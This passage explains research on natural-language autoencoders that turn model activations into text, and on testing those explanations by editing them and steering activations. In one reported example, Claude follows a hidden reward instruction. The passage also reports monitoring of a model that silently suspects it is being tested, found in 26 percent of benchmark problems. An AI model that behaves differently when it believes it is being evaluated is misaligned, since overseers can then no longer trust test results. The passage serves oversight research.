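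Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the full text would probably also do well on most of their tests. Their explanations sometimes quote the input but cannot reproduce all of it, because the training texts are longer than the explanations. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, recover the input as an explicit step. One model reconstructs the source text from the activation, and a separate model answers questions about the reconstruction. A reader can compare the reconstruction with the original, but this does not show what the model under study did with the original text.

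### Testing explanations against behaviour

In July 2026 critics complained that interpretability tools were becoming as hard to interpret as the models they explain. Anyone can inspect a probe's weights, whereas an NLA adds two more large networks. They wanted people to trust more complex tools less, at least when nobody can check the answer. One reply was that simple tools also lead people to false explanations, and that what matters is whether someone can test the particular claim.

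Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer is a black box and could describe things the activation does not contain. They recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses and then testing those with other methods. In one such test, researchers edit the explanation, and the reconstructor converts both the original and the edited text into activations. The researchers then add the difference between the two to the model's own activation while the model runs.

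They tried this on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, then added the resulting difference in activations at that one token. When the addition was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and it may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

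A second experiment avoids that problem. A user asks for an odd number, but according to a hidden instruction, even numbers earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers much more common, even though the edit did not mention any number. This is good evidence that the explanation described something the model used. However, the original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

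Other claims can't be tested directly, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so. Anthropic uses NLAs to look for signs of this suspicion, and reports them on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1 percent of the ordinary conversations it checked. To test the measure indirectly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether it moved in the expected direction. It tended to fall when they made test prompts more realistic, and it rose when they pushed the model's activations towards the idea of being tested. They treat the percentages as a way to compare situations, not as a measure of the model's actual level of suspicion. Each transcript takes 50 explanations, or about 25,000 generated tokens.

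*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations make behaviour easier to predict. Three of the researchers had also co-written the NLA paper. They collected odd behaviours from ordinary conversations and measured what happened when they edited the prompts. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B misread a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min", but it made the mistake only once in 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which edits would change a behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with help from an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE.

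None of the three tools improved its predictions. The NLA explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered. The researchers also gave older Claude models short descriptions of four behaviours from the NLA paper, including the switch to Russian and the planned rhyme. In at least 60 percent of attempts, one of the model's first three guesses matched the cause that the NLA had suggested. Plausible causes were therefore already easy to list, but choosing between them was harder.

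For behaviours like these, experiments on the prompt are a practical alternative. A full investigation, with 10 to 15 edits and a review of the results, cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, excluding the cost of running the model under study. Such experiments require an observable behaviour and an editable cause. There may be neither when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, and in that case there is also no simple way to check an NLA's output.
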